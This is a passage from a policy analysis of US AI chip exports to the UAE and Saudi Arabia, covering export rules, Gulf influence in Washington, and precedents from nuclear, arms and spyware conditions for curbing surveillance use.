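The rule made Washington's promise to supply chips more credible, but did so by weakening its threat to stop supplying them. Soliman proposed a fixed timetable for delivery after approval, which would have reassured the UAE while leaving Washington free to refuse the next order.

Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's cloud company Core42, said in July that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security, and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company benefits directly from the change. Washington can still check some shipments because BIS keeps an export-control officer in the UAE, but it no longer receives the reports on new chips that licences required.

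### Power regained in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since recovered some control over Chinese use of the data centres. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other states under arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is a total performance score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

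The November rule's restriction on remote access applies worldwide under Part 744 of the export regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers approved buyers in the UAE, because the July rule left Part 744 in force for them. Just Security warned in the summer that the UAE upgrade had removed limits on Chinese remote access. That warning was sound at the time, but the November rule has made it partly out of date. The restriction does not cover smaller amounts of computing power or the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

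The rule also shows how Washington can use future chip sales to control chips that operators already have. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS adds that it may downgrade the export status of a country that tolerates evasion. If that happened to the UAE, it could lose much of what it gained in July, including easier access to military goods.

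Washington therefore still has considerable leverage over whether the UAE serves Chinese customers. The rule makes no comparable threat about surveillance or repression.

### What the April 2027 deadline preserves

Washington's remaining power to withhold chips varies from one Gulf buyer to another. It is greatest where supply stops unless officials act.

| Buyer | If Washington does nothing | How Washington could stop new chips |
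|---|---|---|
| Humain | No further licences | Refuse or delay an application |
| MGX and unlisted Emirati companies | No licences | Refuse or delay an application |
| G42 and Core42 | Licence-free access ends on 6 April 2027 | Let the approval expire, or amend the rule sooner |
| Emirati government and armed forces | Licence-free access continues | Amend the rule |
| Listed American companies in the UAE | Licence-free access continues | Amend the rule |

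The deadline gives Washington leverage over G42 because the company loses its access if officials do nothing. BIS can ask for something in return for renewal.

G42 could weaken this leverage by buying as many chips as possible before April, since the July rule sets no limit. But it would need somewhere to install them, because chips left in a warehouse would lose value quickly. Khazna finished two buildings in December, which OpenAI is due to use. By Soliman's ratio of 500,000 chips to a gigawatt, they will hold about 100,000. With 96% of the planned campus unfinished, G42 will probably still lack most of the chips it wants when April comes, so slow construction has protected American leverage better than the rule has.

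The deadline does not restrain the Emirati armed forces and other government agencies, whose approval has no end date. After April they could still import chips and run them themselves. They would need a licence to import new chips for G42 to use, because the rule requires every end user to have approval and the agencies' approval does not cover their contractors. Enforcing that limit would depend on someone detecting who was running the chips.

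BIS also tied the deadline to G42's nationality rather than its conduct. G42 might meet the condition by selling enough shares to Americans, without accepting any new limit on how it uses its chips. If it missed the deadline, the Emirati leadership's influence in Washington at the time would partly determine whether officials let the approval lapse.

If G42 becomes American, BIS will have to decide whether to treat it like Microsoft and the other American companies on the list, whose approval never expires. If it does, Washington would have more legal authority over G42 as a company but would need a new rule to withhold the next shipment.

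## How buyers gain influence over Washington

The relationship that gives Washington leverage over Gulf buyers also gives those buyers influence over Washington. An American official who expects the United States to lose investment or military help by refusing a buyer's request has a reason to agree, even if the buyer never makes a threat. If the chip sales increase this influence, Washington may excuse conduct it would otherwise oppose, which would be one of the losses to weigh against the gains from the sales.

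### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two risks that every ally faces. Its partner may abandon it, by leaving the alliance or failing to help in a crisis, or entrap it, by drawing it into a conflict over interests it does not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that firmly backs its partner is less likely to lose it, but the partner may take more risks because it expects to be rescued.

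Snyder thought that the ally that needs the other less has more bargaining power. By that measure the UAE should be weak, since it faces Iran across the Gulf without an American defence treaty. Gulf rulers have long feared abandonment. In 2019 drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's main oil-processing plant, and Washington blamed Iran but did not strike back. A Gulf state can make abandonment less likely by giving Americans more to lose in the region. Just Security notes speculation that Gulf governments committed themselves to American AI partly to keep Washington's military support once oil matters less.

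The UAE also courts other partners, which makes its loyalty more valuable to Washington. Adamson reports that 140 senior Emirati officials visited China in February 2025 to discuss investment, a month before the UAE's national security adviser came to Washington to ask for chips. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX has since put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French AI developer Mistral.

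### Gulf money in American AI

The adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also chairs G42, dined with Trump on 18 March 2025. Three days later the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In April, Adamson expected the UAE to use the pledge as leverage to get the AI Diffusion Rule changed or withdrawn. The administration withdrew the rule in May, though it had other reasons, including complaints from American technology companies and allied governments.

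The pledge may never be met in full, since it amounts to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output of roughly $550 billion. But a promise spread over ten years can influence American officials long before anyone knows whether the UAE will keep it.

Gulf funds have also bought into the leading American AI companies. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) lists many of the deals:

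| American company | Gulf investor | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX (UAE) | Part of a $6.6 billion funding round, October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Mubadala (UAE) | Shares previously held by the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, 2024 |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Part of a $13 billion round, September 2025 |
| xAI | MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | Part of a $20 billion round, reported January 2026 |
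| Aligned Data Centers | MGX, with Nvidia, Microsoft and others | $40 billion purchase of the company |

The Biden administration encouraged this investment too. In June 2023 the White House arranged meetings between Sheikh Tahnoon and executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and Gulf funding for American AI companies rose fivefold in 2024, according to Phenomenal World.

A small shareholder cannot tell a company what to lobby for, but a company that hopes for more of that shareholder's money has a reason not to offend it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, that the prospect of investment in later rounds could give Gulf funds some soft power over the company. Anthropic is also the best evidence so far that this influence has limits. It publicly supported the Diffusion Rule, which capped chip sales to the UAE, when Mubadala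 already held its shares.

OpenAI's position is different because its investor's government is also due to host some of its computing. OpenAI has taken money from MGX, is due to use the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, and has reportedly sought $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026. These ties would give it several reasons to oppose tighter limits on chips for the UAE, but it would have a reason even without Gulf investment because it wants the computing power.

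### The stake in World Liberty Financial

The most contested channel of influence is the president's family. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency firm founded in 2024 by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly bought 49% of the firm for $500 million.

Five days later, four Democratic senators called on Trump to reverse the UAE chip approvals (Warren, Van Hollen and colleagues, 2026, *S. Res. 598*). According to a summary by congress.wiki (2026), their resolution says that $187 million of the first $250 million instalment went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities linked to Witkoff. If those figures are right, these entities received 87% of the instalment.

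| Date | Reported event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives agree to buy the stake, four days before Trump's inauguration |
| 18 March 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon dines with Trump during a visit to seek more chips |
| About 1 May 2025 | A $2 billion deal between MGX and World Liberty becomes known |
| 15 May 2025 | Trump and the UAE's president unveil the Abu Dhabi campus |
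| November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves chips for G42 |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the stake |
| 10 July 2026 | The Commerce Department upgrades the UAE's export status |

In the May deal, MGX paid $2 billion for a stake in the crypto exchange Binance, using World Liberty's digital dollar. World Liberty did not keep the $2 billion, but it could earn interest on the reserves behind the currency. Phenomenal World's description of the deal as a $2 billion commitment to World Liberty is therefore inaccurate.

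The White House has denied any conflict of interest, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. In July 2026 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, asked Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler whether he or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. Kessler testified that he had not, but did not say whether Lutnick had, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026).

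The sequence of events does not prove an exchange. Humain received approval for the same number of chips on the same day as G42, and no Saudi stake in World Liberty is known, so the Saudi approval did not depend on one. The chips also did not come until ten months after the reported purchase. Only the UAE received the July upgrade, which is consistent with the stake having helped, but also with Washington rewarding support in the war.

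Other evidence raises more doubt about how officials made the July decision. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), career staff at the Commerce Department reportedly warned that the UAE's access could let technology reach China, and the administration overruled them. Administrations often overrule staff for legitimate reasons. In August, Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked for the assessments behind the decision and any record of dissent. The dates don't show what reasons officials gave at the time, but those records would.

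The stake could do harm even if it influenced nobody. It gives the Emirati official who wants the chips a continuing business relationship with the president's family, and according to Warren's letter, his side also took board seats. Other governments may conclude that private payments help secure American technology. US officials who sincerely favour the sales will find it harder to persuade anyone that the deals serve the public interest.

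### Data centres within range of Iran

A Gulf government might expect Washington to defend it more firmly once American companies have expensive data centres on its territory. This would increase the United States' risk of entrapment, or being drawn into a partner's conflict. The 2026 war put the data centres in danger, but it was a poor test of whether they could have that effect.

Iran hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline at the start of March and were still offline in July, when Just Security published its analysis. That month, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit the company's sites in Bahrain again.

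American and Israeli strikes on Iran had prompted the attacks on the Gulf states, so the data centres cannot have drawn the United States into this war. Just Security observes that the AI deals did not bind the United States to defend the Gulf. Instead, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh had to deal with the consequences of a war that Washington chose. They had worried that their ally would abandon them, but their experience was closer to what Snyder calls entrapment, in which a state is dragged into its ally's conflict.

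Military bases probably commit Washington to a country's defence more than data centres do. In October 2025, after an Israeli strike on Doha, Trump promised by executive order to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the region but had no chip deal comparable to the UAE's. The UAE also hosts American forces, so Washington already had an interest in defending the country, and the campus adds to it.

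That addition could grow if OpenAI served millions of customers from a gigawatt of computing power in Abu Dhabi, because an attack would then disrupt services far outside the Gulf and give American officials a stronger reason to prevent one. But companies can limit the danger by keeping spare capacity elsewhere or by not building in the Gulf at all. Just Security expects the strikes to make the largest cloud companies hesitate to build new sites there, which would also reduce the influence a host government could gain from them.

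### Support in the war

The clearest evidence that the UAE influenced a chip decision is in the Federal Register, where BIS justified the July upgrade partly by the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

Emirati officials had asked for such a reward. Sheikh Tahnoon and others had lobbied for chips for years and approached the White House directly after the war began, according to The Jerusalem Post. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

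Rewarding a partner that has taken risks is normal diplomacy, and it reduces that partner's fear of abandonment. But a country's military support does not show whether it can be trusted with AI chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown it could keep a data centre secure.

But this influence did not come from the chip sales. The UAE's location, armed forces and hostility to Iran would have made it useful in the war even if G42 had never bought an Nvidia chip. The UAE's case shows that a buyer can obtain better terms, but only the influence that the sales create counts as a drawback of selling.

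### Sudan as a test

If the deals had made Washington more lenient, it should show where Emirati conduct conflicts with stated American policy. Sudan is the best test. In January 2024, United Nations experts said there were credible reports that the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in the civil war there. The UAE denies doing so.

The Biden administration was already cautious about blaming Abu Dhabi. It named the UAE a Major Defense Partner eight months after the experts reported. In January 2025, in its last two weeks, it declared that the RSF had committed genocide, and it sanctioned the group's leader and seven companies based in the UAE, but it did not punish the Emirati government.

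The Trump administration continued in the same way. In September 2025 it issued a plan with Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE to end the war, which gave it a diplomatic reason not to accuse the UAE. In November, after the RSF captured the city of El Fasher and killed large numbers of civilians, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for an end to weapons supplies to the group but did not publicly name the UAE as the source. A week later the Commerce Department approved chips for G42.

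When BIS upgraded the UAE's export status in July 2026, it praised the UAE's controls on trade in military equipment but did not mention Sudan. Controls on private traders would not stop the Emirati government itself from arming the RSF.

The case of Sudan is therefore only limited evidence that the chip sales kept Washington silent. Washington was already avoiding confrontation with the UAE before Sheikh Tahnoon's reported investment and the large chip deals, so much of its restraint must have other causes, plausibly military bases, oil and shared opposition to Iran. No official is known to have dropped a measure on Sudan to protect an AI deal.

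Since 2025, Washington has given the UAE valuable new privileges while the allegations stood. Washington now also has more to lose from a quarrel with the UAE. If a future president considered sanctions on Emirati officials over Sudan, the companies building data centres in Abu Dhabi would have a strong interest in arguing against them.

### Mutual dependence

Dependence on both sides can make a partnership more stable, because each government has a reason to settle disputes before they damage something valuable. Gulf investment can also give Washington power over the investor, because American courts and sanctions can reach the UAE's assets in the United States. Western governments used this kind of power in 2022, when they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A US government committee can also block foreign purchases of American companies on national-security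 grounds.

Threatening to freeze Emirati assets would be extreme, and carrying out the threat might lead other foreign investors to withdraw their money. Mutual dependence is therefore more likely to prevent a break between the two countries than to change the UAE's conduct in Sudan or its treatment of dissidents. It may even discourage Washington from raising those subjects.

A later administration could also withdraw the July upgrade. According to Just Security, the upgrade may be vulnerable if Washington's leadership or its relationships in the region change. Emirati leaders therefore have a reason to keep seeking influence in Washington after getting what they asked for.

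### What Congress can do

Congress has more say over missile sales to the UAE than over AI chip sales there. In March 2026 the administration had to notify Congress of a planned $1.22 billion sale of 400 air-to-air missiles to the UAE (PRIA, 2026). G42 can now buy chips worth more than that without anyone notifying Congress.

The AI Overwatch Act was originally meant to give Congress similar oversight of chip sales. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025)). FDD Action says it copied the process that has applied to arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would send each proposed licence to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution.

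That review would not have covered sales to Gulf companies. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, June 2026) applies to buyers that are located in "countries of concern" or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. Those countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State may add only countries on the US arms embargo list as of 1 January 2026, which did not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The review would therefore have covered a Chinese company's data centre in Abu Dhabi but not one belonging to G42.

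Mast's text would even have loosened some controls on the Gulf. It would have let "trusted" American companies send chips to most countries without a licence if they kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have had to keep most of its computing power in the United States and limit ownership by investors based in countries of concern to 10%. That limit would not have applied to Gulf investors.

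The act is now part of the annual defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include all three (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By 8 December they were in the House text, and Congress was on track to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). Inclusion in the defence bill does not guarantee that a measure becomes law. According to Lawfare, the GAIN AI Act, an earlier measure on chip exports, passed the Senate but was dropped from the final legislation.

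The latest version of the Overwatch Act may give Congress less power than Mast first proposed. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) includes a summary from Senator Jim Banks, the bill's Senate sponsor. According to the summary, the bill would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months and require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that sales of less advanced chips meet certain conditions. The summary does not mention a procedure for blocking a licence. The Chip Security Act could have more effect in the Gulf. As introduced in 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would help detect smuggling but not surveillance.

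Congress could also try to overturn the UAE rule. In March 2026, senators tried to cancel a different BIS rule using a procedure for overturning new regulations, and their resolution reached the Senate calendar (Warren, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *S. J. Res. 112*). By contrast, the February resolution condemning the UAE chip approvals would have no legal force even if the Senate passed it, and it has not moved since the Senate referred it to committee.

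A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Congress could therefore block Gulf sales against the president's wishes only if many members of his own party voted to override him.

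## Whether human-rights conditions can work: arms, nuclear technology and spyware

None of the published terms of the Gulf chip sales restricts surveillance, so there is no direct evidence of whether such a condition would work. But the United States has tried to limit how Gulf buyers use nuclear equipment and bombs, and Israel has tried to limit how they use spyware. The most successful condition required the buyer to give up little, and inspectors could check compliance. Sellers backed down on other conditions when they wanted something from the buyer. A ban on using chips for repression would be especially hard to check, because a bank and a secret police force can run the same computations. Washington could more easily enforce rules about who may use the chips and who runs them.

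### The Emirati promise not to enrich uranium

Most nuclear reactors run on uranium that has been enriched to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235, usually to less than 5%. The same machines can enrich uranium to about 90% for use in bombs. Reprocessing spent fuel extracts plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. Before American companies can sell reactors or fuel to a country, the United States must sign a nuclear cooperation agreement with it, called a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act.

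In its 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up both enrichment and reprocessing. President Obama told Congress that no American partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before. The text, which Congress printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), came with several safeguards:

- The UAE had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before Washington would license any exports. This protocol gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to a country's nuclear activities.
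- If the UAE broke its promise, Washington could stop cooperating, demand the return of what it had supplied and end the agreement.
- Washington would try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel.
- The UAE's terms would be no worse than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons.

The promise has held for almost 17 years. A South Korean-led group has built four reactors in the UAE, and no evidence has emerged that the country has tried to enrich uranium.

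But the UAE had already announced in a 2008 policy paper that it would buy its nuclear fuel abroad. Washington turned that policy into a legal obligation, which made it harder for the UAE to reverse. This case is therefore weaker evidence that a condition can make a government do something it does not want to do.

Washington could try the same approach with surveillance, since both Gulf governments have accepted UNESCO's recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance. But judging by its conduct, the UAE was sincere about its nuclear policy, whereas its record of monitoring critics suggests that it is not sincere about this recommendation.

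### What Saudi Arabia obtained

Saudi Arabia refused similar terms for more than a decade. Its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did, and its energy minister said in 2023 that it would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle". In July 2026 the Trump administration signed an agreement with the kingdom that requires neither the Additional Protocol nor a ban on enrichment. Marco Rubio, who recommended the agreement as secretary of state, had written a bill as a senator that would have required both, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons.

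The United States and Saudi Arabia will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes commercial sense. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5%, and to 20% after a further study. The Wall Street Journal reported that the kingdom could pursue enrichment after ten years even if the study advised against it (cited in Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

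The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on inspections of sites where they work together, instead of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors can enter these sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. The agreement does not clearly allow them to visit sites that Saudi Arabia has not declared. Governments wrote the Additional Protocol because ordinary inspections had missed secret weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea. Washington's chip safeguards have a similar gap, since Microsoft's contract with G42 appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs.

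Defenders of the nuclear agreement make much the same case as defenders of the chip sales. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, says the agreement promises American companies large sales and gives Washington more influence over the Saudi programme. Supporters also argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia, with fewer safeguards.

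The record gives little support to that last argument. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including Russia and China, agreed to supply enrichment technology only to countries with the Additional Protocol or an approved equivalent. The guideline is not binding. Russia and China both had nuclear cooperation with the kingdom, but neither has sold it such technology, so Washington gave up the condition before any rival had undercut it.

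The Arms Control Association expects other states to seek similar terms, and notes that the UAE could use its equal-terms clause to reopen its agreement. These are forecasts, but the clause shows how a concession to one Gulf partner can undo a promise from another. Conditions on chip sales could spread to other buyers or be undone in the same way.

A day after the announcement, Trump added the condition that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, which the text does not require. White House officials still insist on it, according to AGSI. In early December, AGSI expected the agreement to take effect that month. Washington is therefore willing to make political demands of Saudi Arabia, but it made this one after signing, when it had less to withhold.

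### Bombs for the war in Yemen

In early 2021 President Biden stopped selling Saudi Arabia precision-guided bombs and other offensive weapons, to press it to wind down its war against the Houthi rebels in Yemen, but sales of defensive systems continued. He lifted the freeze in August 2024. KION reported that a State Department spokesman said the freeze had always depended on Saudi policy in Yemen and on efforts to reduce harm to civilians, and that the Saudis had "met their end of the deal".

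The department's best evidence was that Saudi Arabia had not carried out any air strikes in Yemen since a truce in April 2022. But the truce came more than a year after the freeze began. In January 2022 the Saudi-led coalition bombed a detention centre in the city of Saada, killing at least 80 people, and Amnesty International identified fragments of an American-made guided bomb. The freeze could not stop Saudi Arabia from using bombs it already had. By the time of the truce, Saudi Arabia also had other reasons to stop, including a military stalemate and Houthi missile and drone attacks on its oil facilities. The freeze may have helped, but nobody can say how much.

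Washington also had new reasons to resume sales. It hoped for Saudi help over the war in Gaza, according to AFP's *US lifts restrictions on Saudi weapons, with eye on resolving Gaza* (2024), and wanted support against Iran, according to Martin (2024). Two months later the administration approved more than $1 billion in missiles and ammunition for the kingdom, Fortune (2024) reported. Saudi Arabia had met the condition, but because Washington needed its help, it is hard to know whether the US would have kept the freeze if the kingdom had not met it.

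American officials had also done little to find out how buyers used the weapons. The Defense Department administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to Saudi Arabia and the UAE between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, most of it sales. Congressional auditors found in GAO's *Yemen* (2022) that the State Department could not show it had investigated possible unauthorised use of this equipment. Officials at the US military command for the region did not know how their colleagues in the two countries could get the necessary information, according to WTOP (2022). The State Department disputed the auditors' conclusion.

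A bomb leaves a crater, fragments and often a serial number. If American officials could not trace bombs with that evidence, they would have much more trouble tracing a computation, which leaves no physical evidence outside the data centre.

The UAE's attempt to buy F-35 fighter jets shows that a buyer can also reject conditions. Biden paused the $23 billion arms package that included the jets, then let it proceed subject to negotiations on how the UAE could use and protect them. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing "sovereign operational restrictions" among its reasons. Days earlier it had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale is not an equal substitute for the F-35, but it was good enough for the UAE to refuse the US conditions.

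### What studies of military support have found

Statistical studies give little reason to expect that military support by itself improves a recipient's conduct. *Instruments of Security or Tools of Repression?* (Shannon Blanton, 1999) compared developing countries' arms imports with their records on abuses such as torture and political imprisonment from 1982 to 1992. Countries that imported more arms tended to have worse records. Repressive governments may buy more weapons, so the pattern does not prove that the imports caused the abuse.

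*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) found that, with a few exceptions, governments that received more American military aid between 1990 and 2004 cooperated less with Washington. One explanation is that governments can take the aid and ignore the demands when they know Washington needs them.

The strongest causal evidence comes from Colombia. In *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots*, Dube and Naidu (2015) compared municipalities with and without army bases as US military aid to Colombia rose and fell. To rule out the possibility that violence in Colombia was driving the aid, they used changes in US military aid to the rest of the world. When aid rose, attacks by paramilitary groups that colluded with the army increased more in municipalities with bases, and attacks by left-wing guerrillas did not fall.

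This happened even though a US law, the Leahy Law, bars aid to military units that commit gross human-rights violations. The army units could pass the benefits of the aid to armed groups that the vetting did not cover. A chip buyer could similarly process data for a security service that is not its official customer. Unlike Colombia, the Gulf states pay for their weapons, and the Leahy Law does not generally cover such purchases.

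### Pegasus as Israeli diplomacy

Both Gulf governments used Pegasus, a phone-hacking program, against critics. Its maker, NSO Group, sold it only to governments, on the condition that they use it against serious crime and terrorism. The Israeli Defence Ministry had to approve each export.

Israeli leaders used those approvals to build ties with other governments, according to a New York Times investigation by Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti (2022). They offered Pegasus to the UAE in 2013 to repair relations after Israeli agents killed a Hamas commander in Dubai. Saudi Arabia bought it in 2017. In 2020 the UAE and Bahrain recognised Israel in the Abraham Accords, and Saudi Arabia opened its airspace to Israeli flights to the Gulf. The spyware probably helped, though shared fear of Iran and the UAE's hope of buying F-35s were stronger reasons to cooperate.

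The investigation also describes Israel's attempt to use its power to stop the supply. NSO had cut off Saudi Arabia after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, then restored its access the next year with the Israeli government's encouragement. In 2020 the Defence Ministry declined to renew the export licence because of Saudi abuses. Pegasus needs constant maintenance, so the Saudi system began to fail. The crown prince called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, whose office had the problem fixed.

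This threat was technically stronger than the one Washington has over chips, because chips keep working without their maker's help. It failed because Israel's government valued Saudi cooperation more than the condition.

NSO did sometimes enforce its terms. In 2020 it discovered that a client had hacked the phones of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyers in London. It warned one of the lawyers and later ended the contract. An English judge found that the ruler's agents had carried out the hacking. But the victims were prominent people in a British court case, and an Emirati blogger had far less chance of such a warning.

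In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its trade blacklist, which restricted the company's access to American technology, because governments had used its tools against journalists, activists and others. Israel soon cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37, removing Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported. This was a larger change than years of complaints about Pegasus had produced.

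The earlier US blacklisting did not end the spyware trade. In December 2021 Citizen Lab listed Saudi Arabia among the likely customers of Predator, a rival spyware product. The United States did not blacklist Predator's makers until 2023.

### What made the conditions hold

The four cases suggest that a condition is more likely to hold if the buyer accepts it before delivery, inspectors can check compliance, other suppliers apply the same condition, and the seller is willing to stop supplying.

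| Condition | Accepted before delivery | Inspectors can check it | Other suppliers applied it | Willingness to stop supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: no enrichment | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Written into the agreement | Has held |
| Saudi Arabia: no enrichment | Never accepted | Fully only with the Additional Protocol | Mostly | Washington held out for years, then signed | Washington dropped it |
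| Saudi Arabia: wind down the war in Yemen | No, nearly six years into the war | Air strikes yes, the weapons used much less | No | Yes, for over three years | Met after a truce |
| Pegasus: only against crime and terrorism | Yes | Rarely | No | Occasional and reversible | Clients broke it repeatedly |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the success could also be explained by the UAE's lack of much desire to enrich uranium. A condition that passes every test may still fail if the buyer badly wants to break it.

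US officials could still add a surveillance clause to Humain's next chip licence or to the renewal of G42's approval. They have already missed that chance with the Emirati armed forces and other agencies, whose approval is open-ended.

The United States also needs less help from other suppliers with AI chips than it did with fighter jets, except for small orders that Huawei could fill. A shared rule among exporters would therefore add little protection against phone-tapping unless China joined it.

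The previous cases suggest that Washington's willingness to stop supplying chips over surveillance is the weaker point. Even a president who wanted to act would need to know that a buyer had broken the rule.

### What inspectors could check about a chip

An inspection would have to answer five questions, which become harder as they approach what a rights condition is about.

1. **Where is the chip?** A trusted server can send it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 km away. A chip in Beijing, about 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, could not answer a server there in less than 60 milliseconds.
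2. **Who owns and operates it?** Inspectors can compare serial numbers with sales records, count racks and examine company accounts.
3. **Who are the customers?** The operator can verify identities and keep records for auditors, although a ministry could hide behind a contractor.
4. **How much are the chips doing?** Electricity meters and activity logs show how hard a site is working. Providers may also be able to distinguish training a large model from running one by the pattern of computation, as Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing Through the Cloud*.
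5. **What is the work for?** Transcribing a bank's customer calls and transcribing intercepted calls use the same software in the same way. Only the source of the recordings and the people who read the results differ.

Location checks work well against smuggling to China but do little to protect human rights, because they cannot distinguish a hospital's computer from one in a police building across the street.

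Measuring total use would not reveal a phone-tapping programme either. At the transcription speed assumed earlier, the programme would need about 1,150 of G42's 35,000 approved chips. By the Middle East Institute's ratio, these would draw 2.3 of the site's 70 megawatts, which ordinary changes in demand could hide. Nor would the recordings stand out in the network traffic, because all the country's calls would average about 15 gigabits per second at the standard rate for uncompressed telephone audio, and a single modern data-centre link can carry 100 or more.

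Random inspections would do better. If inspectors examined 100 of the 35,000 chips at random, they would have a 96% chance of choosing at least one of the 1,150. But they would have to recognise the work, and if they could identify intercepted calls only one time in ten, their chance of detecting the programme would fall to 28%. The calculation assumes that the operator could not stop the work when the inspectors arrived.

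Recognising intercepted calls would require access to the recordings or to records of where they came from. No government is likely to show foreign inspectors its intelligence files. Companies would object too, because the same access would expose their customers' medical records and trade secrets.

### What an American operator can see

An American company that runs the data centre can answer the first four questions continuously and does not have to wait for an inspection.

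How much a cloud company knows about a customer's work depends on what it sells. If the customer uses the company's transcription service, the company knows how much speech the customer is transcribing. If the customer rents whole machines and installs its own software, the company may see little more than hours of use. Customers can also encrypt data with keys that the company does not hold.

The best example of a provider enforcing its terms is Microsoft's dispute with Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that stored Palestinians' phone calls in the company's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio,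 were in the Netherlands.

Microsoft opened a new investigation. Its investigators examined the company's accounts, internal documents and messages, but did not read the unit's files, out of respect for customer privacy. The company's records supported parts of the report, including its account of the unit's data storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services. In September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

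The case shows that a provider can enforce a rights condition against an important customer, even the military of a close American partner, but that enforcement can be slow. Microsoft had the relevant business records but did not draw the right conclusion until journalists told it where to look. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's rule did not stop the surveillance because another company might still accept the work.

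Similar enforcement would be harder in Abu Dhabi. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company and Israeli intelligence. In the UAE, a source who helped reporters expose state surveillance would risk a long prison sentence, and local newspapers would not publish the story. Auditors would have to do much of the investigating that journalists did in the Israeli case.

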